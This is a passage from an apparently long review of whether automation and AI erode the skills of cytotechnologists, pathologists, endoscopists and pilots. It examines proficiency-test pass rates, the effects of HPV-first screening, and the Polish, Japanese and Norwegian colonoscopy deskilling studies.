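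Many laboratories already kept workloads below the legal limit. In a survey of 31 laboratories that Elsheikh cites, every hospital laboratory and more than half of the others averaged 100 slides or fewer per cytotechnologist per day, even when slides on which staff viewed only the machine-selected fields were counted as full slides. But about a fifth of the hospital laboratories and a quarter of the others gave fewer than 15% of slides a full manual review. The survey included few large commercial laboratories, where pressure to raise output may be greatest.

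## Proficiency tests and the shrinking volume of cytology

The United States requires all cytotechnologists and pathologists who read cervical slides to pass a proficiency test every year. Congress ordered the test in 1988, after newspaper reports about careless laboratories, but for years only Maryland ran one. National testing began in 2005, two years after the FDA approved the ThinPrep imager, so the results cover most of the period in which the imager could have eroded skill but include no baseline from before it.

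### Ten slides in two hours

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates laboratories, explains the test format in its *Informational Supplement* (2006). Each person has two hours to sort ten glass slides into four categories: unsatisfactory, normal or benign, low-grade changes, and high-grade changes or cancer. Every set has at least one slide from each category. At least three pathologists must have agreed unanimously on each slide, and a biopsy must have confirmed the abnormal ones.

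A correct answer earns ten points, and the pass mark is 90. Calling a high-grade slide normal takes five points off the total, so someone who gets the other nine right scores 9 × 10 − 5 = 85 and fails. False alarms carry a smaller penalty. A cytotechnologist who calls a normal slide abnormal still gets five points, so they can make that mistake twice and still pass if the other eight answers are right. Cytotechnologists get full marks when they confuse low-grade with high-grade changes, while pathologists lose half the points.

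Anyone who fails takes a second ten-slide test within 45 days. If they fail again, they must retrain and take a 20-slide test, and a colleague has to re-examine the slides they read in the meantime. If they fail the 20-slide test too, they must stop reading cervical slides until they have had 35 hours of further training and passed a retest.

Pathologists who normally see only slides that a cytotechnologist has screened may take the test the same way, with the cytotechnologist's marks and diagnosis, so their results can reflect assisted reading. Cytotechnologists, and the few pathologists who screen their own slides, have to search unmarked slides.

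It is less clear whether test-takers may use an imager. The rules date from 1992, before location guidance existed, and specify glass slides. In *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (2006), a consortium of professional societies objected that the test did not account for computer-assisted screening, although the law calls for normal working conditions where practicable. This objection implies that people were taking the test without an imager. CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009) proposed changes to accommodate semi-automated screening. The College of American Pathologists runs one of the approved tests, and its *PAP PT Program General Information* (2025) still describes ten glass slides and does not mention imagers. However, under a general rule in CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program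 Requirements*, laboratories must handle test samples with the same instrument or method as patients' samples.

If most cytotechnologists do take the test by hand, it is an annual check of unaided performance across a whole country's workforce.

### Pass rates since 2005

CMS's *National Cytology Proficiency Test Results* covers the first eight years, and CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results* and CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* continue the series. These are the results of first attempts:

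| | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists who passed | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Pathologists who work with a cytotechnologist | 90% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Pathologists who screen their own slides | 67% | 92% | 90% | 89% | 84% |
| Number of cytotechnologists tested | 6,530 | 5,898 | 4,912 | 4,254 | 3,939 |

(CMS prints 90% for the second group in 2015, but its own counts, 5,367 passes out of 5,457, come to 98%.)

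Cytotechnologists' pass rate had already reached 97% by 2007. People don't get that much better at spotting abnormal cells in two years, so most of the rise probably came from familiarity with the test and from better slides. Some weak readers also stopped reading cervical slides. Davey, Goodrich and colleagues mention pathologists who gave them up because they saw too few or had had trouble passing the test.

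After that the failure rate hardly changed until 2025, when all three groups did worse. From 2015 to 2023, 2.3% of cytotechnologists failed their first attempt, and the rate never exceeded 2.5% in a single year. In 2025, 3.0% failed. A rise that large would be unusual by chance, although up to five people share a set of slides in the College's test, so one difficult slide can cause several failures.

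Something that affected everyone at once, such as harder slides, seems a likelier cause of this than a slow loss of searching skill from using the imager that happened to surface in one year. Failures rose further among pathologists who work with a cytotechnologist, from 2.1% to 3.2%, even though these pathologists leave the searching to someone else. Among those who screen their own slides, failures rose from 9.6% to 15.8%. Cytotechnologists had a similar bad year in 2010, when 3.2% failed, and recovered the next year.

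### Why the pass rate is a poor gauge

A ten-slide test is a poor measure of one person's skill, but this matters less for national figures. Suppose every set held two high-grade slides and cytotechnologists caught each of them 99% of the time. About 2% would fail for missing one. If they caught only 98%, about 4% would fail. Among 4,000 people, failures would rise from 80 to 160, which CMS would almost certainly notice. *Gynecologic cytology proficiency testing failures* (2011) attributes 76% of cytotechnologists' failures in the College's first four years of testing to missing a high-grade slide.

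The choice of slides is the bigger problem. Crothers, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists*, explain that the College uses a slide in the test only after at least 90% of participants in its educational programme have agreed with the reference diagnosis. According to the consortium's statement, 17.6% of ThinPrep slides with high-grade changes, presumably the subtle ones, failed a check of this kind in one study. A cytotechnologist who has become worse at finding a few small, scattered cells could keep recognising clear-cut slides for years.

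The check also depends on how well cytologists in general read slides. If cytologists everywhere got worse at some type of slide, fewer slides of that type would reach 90% agreement, and the test would get easier. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a steady pass rate can't rule it out.

Test conditions are generous too. Examinees get two hours for ten slides, or 12 minutes each, whereas the maximum legal workload works out at under five minutes per slide. Consumer groups sued the government over this gap in 1993 and won at first, but the government eventually kept the two hours, partly because tests contain more abnormal slides, which take longer to read. At least two of the ten slides must be abnormal, and everyone taking the test knows it. Given the prevalence effect, examinees should be readier to report abnormalities than they are on a normal working day. The test is also a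 poor measure of how well they search when they have no particular reason to expect an abnormality.

Laboratories normally get at least 30 days' notice of a proficiency test. A cytotechnologist who has lost skill while using an imager could spend those weeks reading whole slides by hand, and might recover much of that skill before the test.

People also change their behaviour because of the scoring. Lane (2009), in *Performance in the test setting*, summarises a study by Hughes and colleagues that compared answers to the same slides in the College's test and in its educational programme. In the test, people called more normal slides abnormal and missed fewer abnormal ones. This is sensible when the test penalises misses so heavily, but the results then reflect a threshold for calling slides abnormal that people may not use at work.

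The test still has some value. The 2009 CMS proposal describes a study of 85 people, mostly cytotechnologists, in which a contractor rescreened 500 slides that each person had previously reported. Their accuracy at work correlated moderately with their test scores. But the study finished in 1997, before the imager, and used slides that had not gone through the 90% check.

A falling pass rate would be weak evidence that imagers erode skill, because harder slides, faded stains, the retirement of experienced staff or a smaller caseload could also lower it. CMS's tables do not separate people who use an imager from people who don't, so there is no comparison group. The data for one may exist, since every examinee has a permanent registration number. A researcher with access to individual records could follow the same people over time and compare laboratories that adopted imagers early, late or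 never, which would be far more informative than the national totals.

### Results without a penalty

The College's educational programme avoids some of these problems because nobody loses the right to work over a wrong answer. Laboratories now receive ten glass slides a year and learn how their readings compare with those of other laboratories.

Crothers and colleagues analysed 420,079 readings of normal slides from 2000 to 2011, a period in which laboratories began using imagers. Cytotechnologists mistook 0.9% of them for high-grade changes or cancer in the first six years and 1.0% in the last six, essentially no change. Pathologists' error rate fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. However, the earlier answers came from the educational programme and the later ones from the test, so a change in how cautiously people answered could have masked a change in skill. A loss of skill at searching slides would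 also be more likely to cause missed abnormalities than false alarms.

There is less evidence on missed disease. The same paper cites a finding that people called 1% of high-grade slides negative in the tests of 2006 and 2007. The expected rate, based on the educational results of 2004, was 1.2% for conventional smears and 2.2% for liquid-based slides. Defensive test-taking could explain the improvement. Crothers, Ghofrani and colleagues (2019), in *Low-Grade Squamous Intraepithelial Lesion or High-Grade Squamous Intraepithelial Lesion*, found that cytotechnologists misclassified about 5% of high-grade slides in the educational programme and pathologists 4%. They pooled the answers from 2004 to 2013, so their figures cannot show a trend. Breaking the same answers down by year and by use of an imager might reveal one.

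Wales has a different kind of national series, based on laboratories' routine results. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, follows these from 2001/02 to 2017/18. The clearest change is that the share of samples too poor to read fell from 8.6% to under 2% as liquid-based cytology came in. Women benefited by having fewer repeat tests, but the improvement came from better slides. Routine results depend on the sample, the preparation, the reader and the checks afterwards, so it is even harder to judge anyone's skill from them than from a pass rate.

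### Fewer slides and fewer readers

Even if skill had clearly declined, the cause might be that cytologists now read fewer slides rather than that machines pre-sort them. Many countries test samples for HPV first and make a slide only if the virus is present.

The change was abrupt in Britain. English laboratories examined 3.2 million cytology samples at 59 sites in 2014–15, according to Public Health England's *PHE announces help for cervical screening laboratories* (2016). NHS Digital's *Impact of HPV primary screening* reports that by December 2019 all of England tested samples for HPV first, and that the 45 laboratories still doing the work in early 2019 had merged into eight by the following March. The Royal College of Pathologists cites an estimate that the cytology workload fell by about 70%, and says the job has moved from screening to "targeted interpretation".

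The British Association for Cytopathology's *BAC workforce survey* (2024) covered all 11 laboratories in England, Scotland and Wales. The laboratories received 3.84 million samples but read 548,224 slides, or about one for every seven samples. They employed at least 76 cytoscreeners, 20 of whom were due to retire within five years, and had eight trainees. The number of slides may fall further. England's laboratory guidance, *Cervical screening*, incorporates a 2025 change to the screening interval for women under 50, based on the reasoning that those without HPV can safely wait longer between tests.

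Yet the average laboratory reads nearly as many slides as before, roughly 50,000 a year in the 2024 survey compared with 54,000 in England ten years earlier. Mergers offset most of the 70% drop in national volume by leaving fewer laboratories to share the slides. Whether each reader sees fewer slides depends on how many readers left, so individual readers did not necessarily lose 70% of their practice.

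HPV testing has also changed which slides readers see. Only samples with HPV still reach a microscope, and these should include nearly all the serious disease, so readers lose mainly normal slides. HPV testing therefore resembles a ranking machine that clears six slides in seven instead of one in four. Vaccination, by contrast, reduces the number of high-grade lesions. Crothers and colleagues expected cytologists to see fewer of them and to raise more false alarms as a result.

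In the United States the shrinkage has been slower and has had other causes. In *Proposals to Improve Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2009), CMS counted about 12,500 people reading 60 million smears a year; in 2025, 8,535 people took the proficiency test. The number of cytotechnologists tested has fallen by 40% since 2005. But in Henry and Roberson's *Impact of primary HPV testing on cytology lab statistical analysis* (2023), only 9.6% of responding American laboratories had read any slides from HPV-first screening in 2021. Less frequent screening accounts for some of the lost volume. Many American women have an HPV test and a smear together, and in 28.6% of laboratories the cytologist knows the HPV result before reading the slide, which could shift their threshold for calling it abnormal.

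Some evidence links volume to accuracy. In Poland, *Risk factors of cervical cancer after a negative cytological diagnosis* found that a normal result from a smaller laboratory was less reliable evidence that a woman was free of disease. But it compared laboratories, which may also differ in staff and equipment, and did not follow individual readers as their caseloads fell. Sweden might be a good place to study such readers, because volume there has fallen sharply without AI.

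If low volume does harm accuracy, a minimum caseload would be the natural response, but the American testing rules don't set one. Anyone who reads even one cervical slide in a year has to take the test, and passing is enough no matter how many slides they read.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

None of these records or studies compares how well the same cytotechnologists read slides unaided before and after years of using an imager. The national test comes closest, because it has probably tested thousands of imager users on unmarked slides every year, but no published results show which test-takers use imagers.

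*Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* (Lane, 2011) describes a study in which Elsheikh and colleagues followed four cytotechnologists at work for eight months, longer than in their better-known experiment on speed. Three found significantly fewer abnormal slides on one particular day of the week, and two found fewer in the afternoons, when they also worked faster. Monitoring can evidently detect changes in a single reader, but all four used the imager throughout. Lane also describes a proposal by Renshaw and Elsheikh to measure sensitivity by slipping known abnormal slides into routine work. If cytotechnologists read some of those slides by hand, without notice and year after year, a laboratory could track how well they find abnormal slides without the imager, which the annual test can't do.

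## Studies that test people after the machine is taken away

Researchers in aviation and medicine have measured how well people work without automation they normally use. These studies come closer to testing for deskilling than any in cytology, because they measure unaided performance after people have used the automation. But none of the studies of pilots or practising doctors had a comparison group that never used the automation, and the study of pilots also didn't measure performance before they started using it.

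### Pilots and accountants

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, 73% of those hours in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The pilots still scanned the instruments and handled the controls fairly well. Only two of the 16 ever practised flying from the basic instruments alone, yet on arrival they strayed from an assigned speed 7 times in 48, compared with 4 in 48 on autopilot. Their navigation was much worse. Almost all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight. They usually went wrong because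 they stopped consulting the chart and working out what came next.

They also had trouble with faulty instruments after the researchers disabled the warning system. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates also keep their skill. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8, and pilots who navigate badly might let their minds wander for other reasons.

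Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so some of them may never have navigated much better. An older experiment makes it more likely that their skills did fade. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept their ability to control the aircraft, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position had deteriorated.

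Pilots kept their instrument scanning, but this is weak evidence that cytotechnologists will keep their searching skill, because the dials are always in the same place and a pilot knows roughly what each should read. The skill a cytotechnologist gives up when the imager chooses the fields seems closer to deciding what to check next, which the pilots did badly.

Office workers can lose know-how too. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe an accounting firm whose software calculated depreciation on clients' buildings and machinery and filled in the tax reports. After seven years, the managers dropped the software to simplify the firm's computer systems. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that did not match. The software had always made a certain adjustment automatically, and the accountants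 had not known it was needed. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker.

Some of the accountants in this case had forgotten what they once knew, but two had joined at about the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points, which is never-skilling. The researchers relied on 25 interviews and did not test anyone's skill. The case does show how long a loss of skill can stay hidden. The reports were correct for seven years, so nobody had a reason to ask whether the accountants could still produce them without the software. A laboratory with good machine-assisted results could be in the same position.

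### Three studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while inspecting the lining. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, which is any growth on the lining.

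Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial in which the date determined whether the software was on or off. In the three months before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

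After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53–0.89). The odds are the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma divided by the share that did not.

On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, still lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved alone a few months earlier. In another trial, the same software had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to roughly 34%. Whatever lowered detection therefore seems to have affected days with the AI as well as days without it. A general loss of skill or care could do that, but so could a change in the patients or the workload.

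In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes the study as a sign that top performers slip the most. The two centres with the highest rates fell furthest, by 8.4 and 12.1 points. But Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three anyway. The five women among the endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the five women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall.

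Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it, and kept a running tally of whether detection was improving or worsening. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved, and the others stayed about the same.

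A letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the rooms without AI found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Cancers are usually hard to overlook, so another explanation is that the matching failed to make the groups comparable. If sicker patients tended to go to the rooms without AI, unaided detection would look better than it was, but this would hide a decline only if the imbalance grew over the three years.

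In the most recent study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

The seven inexperienced endoscopists, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, had a combined rate that rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it. Most of the 4.4-point difference between the first and last phases reflects a change in who was doing the colonoscopies. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates, did 299 in the first phase and only 56 in the last. If all seven had repeated their own first-phase rates in the last phase, the group's rate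 would still have risen to 35.8%.

The odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03 (0.79–1.34), adjusted for differences between endoscopists but not between patients. Patients in the last phase were older and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes make finding polyps more likely. The doctors also had more than a year of extra practice by then. Either the change in patients or the extra practice could have hidden a small loss of skill.

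### Does the Norwegian trial rule out the Polish fall?

The six experienced Norwegian endoscopists are the better group to compare with the Polish ones. They found polyps in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12.

The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies just outside that interval, so the Norwegian result excludes a fall as large as the Polish one. For a doctor who starts at 28.3%, an odds ratio of 0.69 means a drop of about seven percentage points, and 0.76 means a drop of about five.

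A smaller loss remains possible. The Polish interval extends up to 0.89, so a true value between 0.76 and 0.89, or a fall of two to five points, would fit both studies. The difference between the two estimates may also be due to chance, since a rough test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Only six people were tested, of whom three improved and three got worse. One went from 14.3% to 27.7% and another from 36.1% to 28.5%. With this much variation between individuals, the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

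### Why the results may differ

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided colonoscopies | On days without AI | In rooms without AI | After removal of the AI |
| Exposure to AI | Up to about 3 months | Up to 3 years | About 180 assisted colonoscopies per experienced doctor |
| What counted as a success | An adenoma or cancer of any size | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
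| Unaided detection | Fell | Did not decline | No reliable change |

The fall appeared in the study with the shortest exposure to AI, though if disuse erodes skill, the longest exposure should do the most damage. The Polish endoscopists, who had been doctors for almost 28 years on average, did about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies each by the study's count, which left some out. They also did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the three months after AI arrived, compared with 795 in the three months before. Research on skill decay gives no reason to expect such a large, rapid loss in people who were still practising.

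**Workload and patients.** Colonoscopies in the Polish study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, so the doctors were busier and the mix of patients was different. Cytotechnologists found fewer abnormal slides when they worked faster, and endoscopists who hurry would probably miss adenomas too. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, criticises the study for not reporting how long the doctors spent withdrawing the tube, which would have shown whether they hurried. She also says it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been assigned to that group at random.

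The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after AI arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062). Their detection rate apparently fell because they found fewer of the less serious growths. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so their endpoint would have missed a loss confined to the smallest ones. It also depends on the endoscopist's own estimate of size, which can drift. Siddique finds it somewhat reassuring that cancer detection did not fall in Poland, but the doctors found six cancers before and eight after, far too few to detect a change.

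Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would explain a sudden fall in detection better than fading skill does. Pedersen and colleagues add that such an effect might last only while doctors still use AI on other days. The Japanese study fits this idea poorly, because AI remained in use in half the rooms and unaided detection held up. The Norwegian doctors had agreed to take part in a study of their detection rates, which may have kept them careful throughout, whereas the Polish researchers collected their data from records afterwards. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

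Workload and patients seem the strongest of these explanations, because both are known to have changed in Poland at the critical time. A comparison group of similar Polish centres without AI could have settled the question.

The same problem affects trials that compare AI with ordinary practice. If using AI on some days makes doctors worse on days without it, the unaided group does worse than it would have before AI, and the AI looks better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility about earlier colonoscopy trials. In Manchester, the same cytoscreeners also read slides both by hand and with the machine, but manual reading still did better, so any such effect was too small to put the machine ahead.

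### Reviews that cite only the Polish study

Many writers still present the Polish result as if it were the only one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the effects of AI on doctors' reasoning and reported direct evidence on lost skill from "only one study", the Polish one, which he treats cautiously as an early signal. But his search ran until August 2026, when the Japanese study had been out for almost a year and the Norwegian trial for more than two months. A commentary from February 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, likewise raises deskilling on the basis of one observational study. Scientific American quotes the physician Robert Wachter, who thinks the Polish findings suggest that even highly skilled professionals might get worse as they come to depend on AI.

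*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, gives a better account. It cites both an observational study that suggested a fall and a prospective trial that found no change, and calls the evidence inconsistent. With the Japanese study added, one study has found a fall and two have not. Yuichi Mori is an author of both the Polish and the Norwegian papers, so this isn't a dispute between rival groups.

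### Trainees who learned with AI

Studies of radiology trainees mostly report gains, but many of them measured performance with the AI still on. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight trainees score lung damage from COVID-19 on chest X-rays, 50 without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with AI always on the screen. With AI, the trainees made smaller errors and agreed with each other more. When the AI was badly wrong, they did not fully follow it. The researchers call this resilience to deskilling, but it concerns how people handle wrong advice while using AI. They did not test whether the trainees read X-rays better or worse without AI afterwards.

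Teaching experiments come closer to testing for never-skilling. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 trainees learned to classify breast ultrasound images. After the training, those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, those taught by an expert scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. According to another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, medical students who trained with AI on 100 cases became better at spotting hip fractures, and the weakest students gained the most. In a similar study with chest X-rays, students who trained with AI did no better than the others, but they had only 15 practice cases and a less accurate AI.

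These results support the view that people can learn from a machine that works as a tutor, but they are much weaker evidence that trainees learn from using one in routine work. A student in a teaching experiment has time to compare their own answer with the computer's, and nobody is waiting for a report. The ultrasound study also compared AI with studying alone, but trainee cytotechnologists would otherwise learn from experienced colleagues, and expert teaching did at least as well as the computer.

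### From the bowel to the slide

Endoscopists and cytotechnologists both search a large area for small, easily missed abnormalities. In both jobs, a detection rate can also be lower because people are more reluctant to act on doubtful findings.

But an endoscopist also has to bring the abnormality into view. The bowel is folded, it moves, and it may not be clean. A doctor who withdraws the tube too quickly or does not look behind a fold can miss an adenoma they would have recognised at once. A cytotechnologist has to search the slide too, but it is flat and its contents stay still, so a steady path across it covers everything. Some of the fall in the Polish study, if it was real, could therefore have come from less careful handling of the instrument, which has no close equivalent in slide reading.

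The machines also take over different amounts of the work. Colonoscopy software can mark only what the camera is pointing at, so endoscopists still practice inspecting the whole bowel when the AI is on. An imager that picks 22 fields removes most of the practice of searching a slide. Colonoscopy is a better guide to biopsy software that outlines suspicious regions on a slide the pathologist still looks over in full. The lack of a decline in Japan and Norway is less reassuring for location guidance and galleries, because those doctors kept searching while they used the AI.

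The endoscopists also found something in roughly a quarter to a third of their patients. Cytotechnologists find abnormal slides far less often in routine screening, so the prevalence effect should be weaker for endoscopists.

Another difference is that the Polish and Japanese doctors did about half their colonoscopies without AI, while cytotechnologists in a laboratory that puts every slide through an imager rarely work without it. After years of this, the cytotechnologists are more like the airline pilots, none of whom still practised navigating by radio beacon.

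## Laboratories now using AI and what their staff report

Many cervical screening laboratories now buying AI already used a machine to pre-sort their slides. They tend to compare the AI with the older machine, which doesn't show how well their staff read slides without either. Pathologists who read biopsies mostly worked without such help until recently, so laboratories can still measure their unaided performance before AI becomes routine.

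### From 22 fields to a gallery

CAP Today's *Cytopathology in focus* describes Hologic's Genius system as the next generation after the BD FocalPoint and the ThinPrep imager. Readers now judge a gallery of selected cells instead of 22 fields of view, and Hologic largely lets them decide whether to look at the rest of the slide.

Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues compared the two systems at their own laboratory in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (2025). With the imager, staff did more than five hours of hands-on work at set times of day. With Genius, they did just over an hour, and the timing was flexible. Reviewing a slide took 138 seconds with the imager and 70 with Genius. A reader who looks at all 30 pictures in the gallery in 70 seconds has little more than two seconds for each and no time for the rest of the slide, so most readers probably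 search very little beyond the gallery.

Readers agreed with the sign-out diagnosis about equally often with either system. But that diagnosis presumably came from the laboratory's routine work with the imager. If the first reader had missed something because the imager left it out, a reader using Genius who also missed it would have been counted as correct.

In *Comparison of the Hologic Genius Digital Diagnostics System* (2023), reviewers used Genius to reread 1,994 slides from 2020 without knowing the earlier results. This check is firmer because 555 of the women also had tissue results to compare with. But the earlier readings again came from an imager, so neither comparison can show whether years of using the imager had already changed how well people read slides by hand.

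Some studies include unaided reading. ReachMD, a medical education site, summarises one in which AI assistance raised readers' sensitivity by 14.3 percentage points without lowering specificity. Median review time fell from 175 seconds to 30. The study also reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal slide gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. The AUC was 0.78 for people alone, 0.86 for people with the AI and 0.88 for the AI alone. People who adopted the AI's answers would have done about as well as the assisted readers, so it is unclear how much the readers' own judgment added. Repeating the unaided part with the same readers after a year of assisted work would test for deskilling.

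Staff still have to review a slide manually when it won't scan. In a 2026 paper summarised by CAP Today, Harinath and colleagues found that most problems they met while introducing Genius posed no risk to patients, because unscanned slides remained available for manual review. This safeguard depends on staff still being able to review slides well by hand, and they get less practice as the scanner becomes more reliable.

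Laboratories monitor their staff, but mostly in ways that would not detect a decline in their ability to find abnormal cells. Goyal, Davey and colleagues report a College of American Pathologists survey in which 399 of 451 laboratories (88.5%) recorded how often pathologists disagreed with cytologists' interpretations. This disagreement rate can reveal a cytologist who misjudges cells, but it leaves out most missed abnormalities because a slide that a cytologist wrongly calls negative usually never reaches a pathologist.

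According to the British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI assisted digital cytology*, the time savings predicted for the NHS come from modelling, and the researchers recommend studies in working laboratories. Those studies could also measure cytoscreeners' skill at screening slides without AI, before laboratories introduce it and again later.

### The Chinese screening programme

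An older programme in China shows how often people disagreed with an AI when they did not know its answer. In 2017 and 2018, 703,103 women in Hubei province had cervical screening with a system called Landing CytoScanner. The AI scored the cells on each slide and displayed the 20 most suspicious image patches. Cytotechnicians graded the slides that the AI called abnormal and gave the rest only a rapid review (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020, *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*).

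Separately, five cytologists used ordinary microscopes to read all the slides the AI had classified as abnormal and a random tenth of those it had classified as normal. They agreed with the AI on 63,233 (99.1%) of the 63,811 slides classified as normal.

Such a high figure could mean that the AI was good or that the cytologists deferred to it. They probably did not defer to it if the study ran as described, because they did not know its results and the normal slides were mixed with the abnormal ones. The AI had classed about 35% of the slides as abnormal, so the cytologists also had no reason to assume that the next slide would be normal.

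But the 99.1% figure is weak evidence that the AI was good, since a cytologist who called every slide normal would have scored 100%. The biopsies are more informative. Of 1,088 women with CIN2+, the cytologists had called the slides of 23 normal, and the AI had called one normal. As in the Manchester trial, these figures leave out any lesion that both readings missed.

The two sets of readings also agree more closely than one would expect. The AI graded 10,805 slides as worse than the mildest abnormal category, and the cytologists called none of them normal. In Manchester, where people read the same slides with and without a machine, 114 of the 691 women with CIN2+ had a slide flagged in only one of the two readings, compared with 24 of 1,088 in Hubei. The programmes used different rules for referring women, so the comparison is rough. The Hubei cytologists worked for the company's own laboratory,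 and university pathologists reviewed the results afterwards, which may have brought some of the readings closer together.

Automation complacency could more easily have affected the cytotechnicians' rapid reviews, which the 99.1% figure does not cover, because they knew that the AI had classified those slides as normal. In the random sample, the cytologists found changes serious enough for a colposcopy on 65 slides that the AI had classified as normal. At that rate, the whole programme would have had about 650 such slides, and the rapid reviews were the only chance to catch most of them.

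The programme also almost had the comparison group needed to test for deskilling. Over two years, the five cytologists read an average of nearly 20,000 slides each by hand, while 12 cytotechnicians worked with the AI. But Bao and colleagues compared the AI with the cytologists and did not compare how well the two groups read slides without it.

### Biopsies and lymph nodes

Tissue laboratories started using AI later. For *Computational pathology in 2030*, Berbís, McClintock and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in the winter of 2020–21. The experts agreed that laboratories would use AI routinely by 2030. When the survey was published, typical tissue laboratories were not yet using any AI routinely.

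By August 2024, 85 of the 224 Chinese pathologists who answered a survey had used AI in pathology, according to Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative study of pathologists’ perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system*. They recruited partly through hospitals in a cervical cancer study, so the true share may be lower. They also note that pathology accounted for less than 0.5% of the AI devices approved in the United States by the end of 2024, and radiology for 76%.

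*Making Pathologists Ready for the New Artificial Intelligence Era* (Vos, Hebeda and colleagues, 2025) lists ways AI could save pathologists time, such as looking for tiny deposits of cancer in lymph nodes, filtering out negative biopsies and counting dividing cells. These uses would affect skill differently. A pathologist who gets a lymph node with suspicious spots marked can still examine the rest of it. If software filters out a negative biopsy before anyone looks, the pathologist loses the practice of reading it and the chance to correct a mistake.

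*Pathology in the artificial intelligence era* (Gaffney and Mirza, 2025) describes software that marks possible cancer in prostate biopsies so that the pathologist can concentrate on grading it. This division of labour is much like that between the imager and the cytotechnologist.

Zhu and colleagues cite two studies in which pathologists responded differently to the software. In a study by Tolkach, pathologists found even false alarms useful because they pointed to areas that deserved another stain. In a small study by Meyer, pathologists were willing to trust the AI whether or not it was accurate. The pathologists in Tolkach's study got extra practice on difficult tissue, while those in Meyer's may have mainly practised agreeing with the AI.

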